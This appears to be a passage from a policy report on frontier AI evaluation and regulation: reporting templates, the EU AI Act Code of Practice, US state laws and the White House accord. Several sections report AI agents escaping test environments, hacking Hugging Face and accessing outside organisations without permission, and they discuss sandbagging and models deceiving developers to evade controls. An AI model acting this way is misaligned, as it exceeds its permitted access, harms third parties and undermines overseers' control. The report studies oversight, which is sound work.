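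Training to the test is mainly a risk when the questions are fixed and public. Reporting formats pose less of this risk because they leave the choice of questions open, but they can still influence which tests developers run. The first version of STREAM covers neither red-teaming nor studies of how much a model helps people do harm, so a company that wanted a good STREAM score would have little reason to spend money on either.

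Some reporting fields make it harder to present results selectively. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer can make a model look less dangerous by testing it only with its safeguards on, even though users may later find ways around them. STREAM requires developers to state which safeguards were active. A developer that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score is harder to catch, because outsiders may never learn about the other versions.

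Public scoring can lead companies to disclose more. For the 2024 transparency index, they published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Scores were lower in 2025, which suggests that such gains may not last, but the indicators had been revised, so this is uncertain.

Reuel and colleagues argue that earlier documentation schemes saw little uptake partly because teams had to enter information that already existed elsewhere. Their tool gathers what it can automatically from existing sources, though most fields remain empty for a typical benchmark (median completeness was 10.7%). It scores how complete each benchmark's documentation is, but it sets no pass mark and does not rank anyone by completeness. Developers therefore have less reason to game the score, but a company that doesn't mind visible gaps also has little reason to fill them.

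A template is harder to fill in by rote if developers have to commit themselves to something. Under STREAM, developers should state what evidence would disprove their conclusions about a model, and whether they registered this in advance. None of the three system cards from 2025 specified such evidence concretely.

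## The EU Code of Practice and its harmonised standards

Developers decide most of what goes into a public system card. In the European Union, however, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them for serious risks, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can check how they ran the tests.

### The duty to evaluate

Under the Act, a "general-purpose" model is one that can do a wide range of tasks, and its "provider" is the company that develops it and offers it in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text in force since July 2026, requires providers to keep records of how they tested a model and what they found, and to give them to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk".

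Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* quotes the definition of systemic risk, which is a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of a model's reach or its effects on areas such as public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

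The Act, as quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires providers of these models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

Few standardised protocols exist for AI evaluation. ISO/IEC is still drafting its standard for testing generative text systems, and guidance from NIST and the International Network is voluntary. The EU has filled the gap for now with a code of practice.

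### What signing the Code does

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) is specific to models with systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary and doesn't change a company's duties under the Act, but it gives the company a recognised way to show that it meets them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. However, the safety chapter states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the law. Companies that don't sign must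 use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply, and Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had told them to expect more scrutiny.

By September 2026 the Commission had listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

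### What counts as a rigorous test

Appendix 3 of the safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is as accurate as possible within the test setting. A developer can show it by using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, repeating the test under different conditions, or reading the transcripts closely. The cut-off answers and faulty puzzles in the government institutes' joint exercises were failures of internal validity.

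For external validity, the developer might document how the test environment differs from real use and how varied it is.

The Code defines reproducibility narrowly, as getting consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Korea's and Singapore's institutes got different scores for the same agents, but each had used its own software, so the gap was not a failure of reproducibility under this definition. A developer can provide evidence of reproducibility by securely giving the AI Office its data, code and methods, even if no other laboratory has repeated the test.

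The Code describes qualities that a test should have and gives examples of how to show them, but it does not set a fixed procedure. Two signatories can therefore use different questions, prompts and scoring rules and both comply. The Code sets a common level of quality but does not supply the standardised protocols that the Act mentions.

The Code's rules on elicitation are more concrete. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and must test it with tools and software at least as capable as those customers are likely to use with it. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). For model M, making each request for help with a crime only once, in plain words, would not be enough. If criminals could realistically retrain M to stop refusing, the testers would have to try that too.

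Samwald and colleagues also say that the testing team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, shown, for example, by a PhD or three years of relevant work. The team should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

### One model, from notification to report

Suppose M's developer notifies the Commission on 11 January 2027 that M will cross the Act's threshold, and plans to release it on 7 June. The developer must approve its safety framework by 8 February and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

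During development, the developer runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. These tests need not meet Appendix 3. Before release, it must carry out a full assessment. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
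- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The developer must also look for other systemic risks that the model could create. For each risk, it works out how harm might happen, runs evaluations and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". If the risk is unacceptable under the developer's own framework, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model's release or withhold it, and then repeat the assessment.

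The developer must deliver its Model Report to the AI Office by 7 June. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. It gives all the relevant test results, with the method, scoring, elicitation and any comparison with human performance. It also compares the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model is fully elicited.

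The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Because the samples are random, the developer can't choose only the flattering ones. But if one transcript in ten contained a particular fault, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five samples showed it. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

After releasing a model, the developer must update the report if something seriously undermines its case that the model is safe. If the cause is a change the developer makes to the model, it must finish updating the report before customers get the new version. While the model is one of its most capable, the developer must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model qualifies as no riskier than an earlier one.

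The developer must separately report serious incidents. The initial report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

### Who sets the pass mark

Because each developer writes its own framework, it decides how much risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, it must define measurable capability levels, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests are inaccurate or safeguards fail. But the Code sets no numerical limits, so developers can still draw opposite conclusions from the same score.

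Some of the Code's definitions also depend on what the industry does. The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as best at a given time, so the standard falls if every developer tests poorly. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology beyond best practice.

The drafters respond that AI safety is changing too fast for fixed methods, and that a flexible text read in the light of its purpose will last longer. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently, and the Commission has published guidance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the Code's rules on who in a company manages risk, and gives a detailed checklist.

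Flexibility makes sense for test methods, since a test from 2025 may be too easy for a model from 2027. That is a weaker reason for letting each company decide how much risk the public should bear, and the checklist covers who is responsible, not how much risk is acceptable. The requirement for measurable levels does make it harder to rely on words such as "severe", which Stelling and colleagues found in several companies' earlier frameworks.

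### Outside evaluators and their cost

The Code requires outside evaluators, as well as the developer's own team, to test models for systemic risk. The outside evaluators must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The Code does not state how large a fee would make an evaluator financially dependent.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the Code was published, and the developer must have no good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must not score more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, and must have no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

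However, a benchmark can miss a real difference between two models, as the easier version of the virology test may have done with OpenAI's o3 and o1. The Code's other conditions reduce this risk, and the developer must justify to the AI Office its use of the exception.

The other exception applies when a developer looks early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and cannot find any. It must then account for the added uncertainty from the lack of outside testing when it assesses the risk.

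This exception addresses one of the main objections to the requirement. Industry critics of an earlier draft argued that few outside experts could assess these risks, that no established criteria existed for judging their tests, and that the AI Act lets developers choose internal testing. They wanted the Code to encourage outside evaluation rather than require it. The final text keeps the requirement, but a shortage of evaluators does not block a release. A developer that offers evaluators poor terms might therefore find none and still release its model, although it would have to explain the failure in its report.

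The industry critics also considered the draft too long and repetitive. The full process is expensive because it requires specialists, computing power and several weeks of testing. The drafters respond by pointing to the principle of proportionality, under which developers do more work when the risk is greater. Developers can reuse earlier assessments that still apply, cover several related models in one report and share test methods. Smaller companies can provide less detail and ask the AI Office for help.

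After release, the developer must also give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exception for similar models applies. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

### What stays confidential

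The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and must protect the confidential information in it. A signatory has to publish a summary of its report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs to include only a high-level description of the results and safeguards, and the signatory can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

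Outsiders will therefore often be unable to compare two developers' results. The AI Office can compare them more easily because it sees the full reports, but the developers may have run different tests.

The drafters cite security and trade secrets as reasons for confidentiality, but neither explains why a developer should be able to omit basic details such as a confidence interval. The Act lets the Commission set measurement methods to make developers' documentation "comparable and verifiable", but the provision mainly covers training computation and energy use, not safety tests.

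Outsiders may find the evaluators' own publications more useful than the summaries. Under the Code, evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, subject to any confidentiality agreement.

A regulator outside the EU would normally see only what the public sees. But Article 78 of the Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in countries that have suitable confidentiality agreements with it. Under such an agreement, the foreign regulator in M's case could get the evidence behind the 83%, but wouldn't have to accept the developer's conclusion.

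### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write these standards. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that meets it gains a "presumption of conformity". Regulators must assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

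This is a stronger legal position than signing the Code provides. An ISO/IEC standard has the same effect only if it also becomes a harmonised European standard.

CEN and CENELEC's main task is to write standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide which emergency patients to treat first. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. The first of the draft standards to reach public consultation, on quality management, did so only in October 2025.

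In September 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that she opposed delaying the Act and that the standards had to be ready (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). Two months later the Commission proposed a delay, with the new date tied to the readiness of standards and of the bodies that would assess companies against them (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The AI Omnibus, which amends the Act, has since postponed the rules to the dates given in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

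| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay does not change the duties on general-purpose models. In mid-2027, a hospital could buy a system for sorting emergency patients that runs on M. M's developer would already have to assess and report on the model, but the company that built the system would not yet have to meet the high-risk rules. The developer's report might cover biological weapons and cyberattacks in detail but give little evidence of whether the system puts patients in the right order.

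Harmonised standards could eventually cover general-purpose models too. Article 53 allows providers to rely on a code of practice only "until a harmonised standard is published". A standard for these models would therefore replace the Code as the main way to show compliance, and could supply the common test methods that the Code lacks.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office can now demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and ask it to restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" (discussions with companies about their testing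 and safeguards) and to use its formal powers if those fail.

Rules for the Commission's own evaluations took effect on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that the rules cover how providers give access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how it protects confidential information. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work.

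Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protected their models, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine.

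The next requests followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests. In one, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and in another, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

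It is unclear how far the Act applies to models that have not been released. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers' duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Some lawyers disagree, because the Act exempts research and is built around products that companies place on the market. If they are right, the AI Office may have little power over a model that causes harm during testing before release. The Code covers development before release, but it is voluntary.

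The reporting rules have already failed at least once. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

Critics also doubt that the AI Office has enough people to check the reports it does receive. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the Office's evaluation unit at 36 staff, while *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) gives a figure of 38 for the enforcement team. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office had the legal powers it needed but lacked political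 backing, resources and expertise to act immediately. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any fine under these rules or published its own evaluation of a model.

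## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test frontier models. Congress has not passed a similar law, so the main binding rules in the United States come from three states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois's main duties, including the country's first mandatory annual outside audit of large AI developers, do not apply until 2028.

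The texts of all three laws are public. California's is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois's is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The laws share much of their wording. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, Illinois modelled its act substantially on the other two.

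| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 |
| Published report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable summaries |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
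| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Technical standard named | None | None | None |

### Who and what the laws cover

All three laws apply to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the one above which the EU presumes systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York exempts universities doing academic research.

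Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models and report incidents, but the main penalty clauses in all three acts apply only to large developers. A developer has no duties under these rules for a model just below the computing threshold, however capable the model is. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the definitions need updating.

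The laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

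The laws would therefore not cover most of model M's refusal test. Its developer would have to report on M's answers about nerve agents if they were part of a catastrophic risk assessment, but not on M's answers about shoplifting.

### What the public sees and what only the state sees

Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. They include the thresholds for deciding that a model could be dangerous, the safeguards the developer applies, its use of outside testers, and its handling of models it uses only internally. None of the three states sets the thresholds itself. California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" the topics, while New York requires a detailed description of how it "handles" them.

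The state laws don't name a technical standard either. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer could cite NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, but no clause requires it to follow that guidance or any other particular document.

A large developer that releases a new frontier model must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. Because the laws require only summaries, a developer can leave out the prompts, the number of attempts and the confidence intervals. The three developers whose virology results were hard to compare in 2025 could have left out the same details under these laws.

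Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety if published. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Only the state receives incident reports and developers' regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services, an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, or Illinois's emergency management agency. All three states exempt both kinds of document from public records requests, but the agencies must publish anonymised annual reports on incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

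The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if either causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an agent broke out of a test and hacked another company, as an OpenAI agent did to Hugging Face, but nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, the developer would probably have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in this way.

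### One developer under three laws

All three laws would apply in full if M's developer earned $2 billion in 2027 and, in March 2028, released a new version of M trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

A developer can satisfy all three states with one safety framework if it is detailed enough for New York. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

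One system card can also serve in all three states, but Illinois requires the summaries of risk assessments to be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The act doesn't define the format, so the developer would be safer publishing a data file as well as a PDF.

A developer can send the same summary of internal risks to all three states, by default every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule itself, while in New York the state has to agree to the change.

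Incidents have tighter deadlines. If the developer confirms one at 9 a.m. on Monday 3 April, it has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to tell New York's office and Illinois's agency and attorney general. California gives it until 18 April. The developer would probably send all three states the same short report by Thursday. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, each state's law would require the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

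New York and Illinois also require the developer to register its owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. California requires neither, but it protects employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. Illinois has similar protections, while New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

The attorney general of each state can seek a penalty if a developer misstates a result in its system card, breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.05% of that revenue, while the maximum under the EU's rules would be 3%, or $60 million. Repeated violations would cost more, and a public finding that a developer had misled people about a catastrophic risk might hurt it more than the fine.

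### What the Illinois auditor checks

The audit is the main difference between the three laws. A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal risk summaries and false statements.

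The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315 as a move from developers' own reports to independent verification. How much an auditor can verify about a test depends on what went wrong with it.

Suppose a developer reports in a model's system card that the model refused 83% of requests for help with chemical weapons, but the developer's logs show 61%. The section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who found the discrepancy should report it. The audit can therefore check whether reported test results are accurate, as well as whether the developer followed its framework.

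Suppose the logs do show 83%, but the testers never reworded the requests, and a criminal who did would get help far more often. The ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The act doesn't require the auditor to rerun the test or judge its quality. If the developer didn't promise in its framework to reword the requests, it could pass the audit.

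The auditor also does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough. A developer's promise to test each model for 20 days with its safeguards off gives the auditor much more to check than a promise of "appropriate testing".

One argument for an audit this narrow is that an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises without first settling what the key risks are or how to measure them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) finds little agreement on the key risks and says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. But readers who see that a developer "passed its safety audit" may assume that the auditor found its models safe.

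The act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that hires such specialists could qualify. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the act requires neither accreditation nor state approval. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the act doesn't specify them.

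The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

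The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state also gets the redacted copy, but the act gives it no clear right to see the full one. A foreign regulator could read the published version, but would have to trust the auditor about the redacted parts. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so it is unclear when in 2028 the first reports will appear.

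### SB 53 in its first year

In SB 53, the California legislature found that the major AI developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. Since January 2026, the law has allowed the state to penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework.

The first public accusation came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was partly about whether the model was autonomous enough to need extra measures under OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule this out, since an older and less advanced model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. The group added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

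The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". A developer can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly. Because a vague plan is harder to violate, the law may discourage precise promises.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since acted against OpenAI over other events. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 15 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly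 developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

SB 53 leaves other laws in force, so a state lawsuit about unsafe testing does not have to rely on it. As of early December, California does not appear to have obtained a penalty under SB 53 from any developer.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One choice that matters to foreign regulators is how closely the state checks what developers publish. A system card is better evidence if the developer expects someone with legal powers to compare it with the company's records.

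### Patchwork or common standard?

Critics of state AI laws say companies will face a patchwork of conflicting rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the Illinois act "adds to an emerging patchwork" and goes significantly further than the California and New York laws because of the audit.

Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says that together they amount to a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in these states as well as elsewhere in the country.

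New York deliberately moved its law closer to California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The limit is now $1 million rather than $10 million for a developer's first violation, and $3 million rather than $30 million after that. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, including its audit requirement.

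The patchwork objection is weak for public documents because the states' requirements overlap so much. M's developer could write one framework and one system card, and meet the shortest incident deadline everywhere. The objection is stronger for the future, because New York's office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, three attorneys general may interpret the same words differently, and a fourth state could require its own audit under different rules.

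California and New York can let developers meet state incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, if one exists. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule also requires comparable independent audits.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can pre-empt (override) state laws by passing a statute, but it had not done so for these three laws by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the administration's attempts to limit state AI laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".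 In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law. The most prominent case, over Colorado's act, did not settle the point. The Justice Department and xAI both sued, but the state replaced the act with a weaker one before a court ruled.

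Proposals in Congress have changed quickly. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but also create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

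The two representatives' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is a more direct threat to the three state laws. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the three main subjects of those laws. It is open to dispute whether the word "new" excludes duties that states enacted earlier.

On 19 November Trahan published a different plan, "floor preemption". Federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep stricter rules. The Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so this plan may have better prospects there. Illinois could keep its audit if the federal rules were weaker, but someone would have to decide which rules were stricter. That could be difficult if, for example, a federal audit tested the models themselves but took place only every two years.

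## The White House accord and the question of who may audit

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The federal government has no such rule, but on 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise to President Trump to have their safety controls independently assessed. The accord does not define who may do the assessing.

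### What the companies promised

Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it expects from companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks
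- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them

Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into other systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

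The accord creates no new legal duties. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the accord was only "a start".

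A company could still give its promise legal force. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, and that framework must describe how the developer uses outside testers. If M's developer promised a yearly independent audit in its framework and then skipped it, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty.

The largest gap concerns the third layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. M's developer could hire the consultants who designed its controls, give them two weeks to examine one product, and announce that an independent auditor had found the controls to be working. It could then claim to have kept the same promise as a rival that gave a team with no ties to the company six months and full access.

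The phrase "auditor or evaluator" adds to the uncertainty, because the two jobs call for different skills. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while audit firms have experience checking governance, internal controls and supporting evidence. Desai argues that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system.

### Federal access before release

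The federal government also examines some models itself. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the order encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to a model for 30 days before its release. A power company, for example, could use a model to find and fix weaknesses in its network before attackers get access to it.

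The request in earlier drafts was for 90 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the earlier text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) added that the final order requires federal agencies to expand their oversight of advanced AI.

The order relies on a voluntary testing framework, but the government may be able to put strong pressure on companies to cooperate. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a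 licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The framework remains largely secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, AI policy advocates urged Trump to publish it. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the government's records and sued to get them. It received 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

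This secrecy also obscures CAISI's role. CAISI already tests models under voluntary agreements with five developers, so it could plausibly do much of the civilian testing. But outsiders can't tell how the framework divides the work between CAISI and the security agencies, which tests officials run, or what result would lead them to ask for a delay. They also can't check whether the federal tests follow NIST's own draft guidance on evaluation.

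A foreign regulator therefore learns little from knowing that a model has gone through the American process. It cannot tell whether the US government tested for the dangers the regulator is concerned about, or how well the model did.

### Four levels of assurance

Eight months before the accord, Brundage and colleagues had proposed a scale that addresses part of the gap. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At each higher level, the auditors get more access, spend more time and accept fewer of the company's claims without checking them.

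| Level | Duration | Main access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
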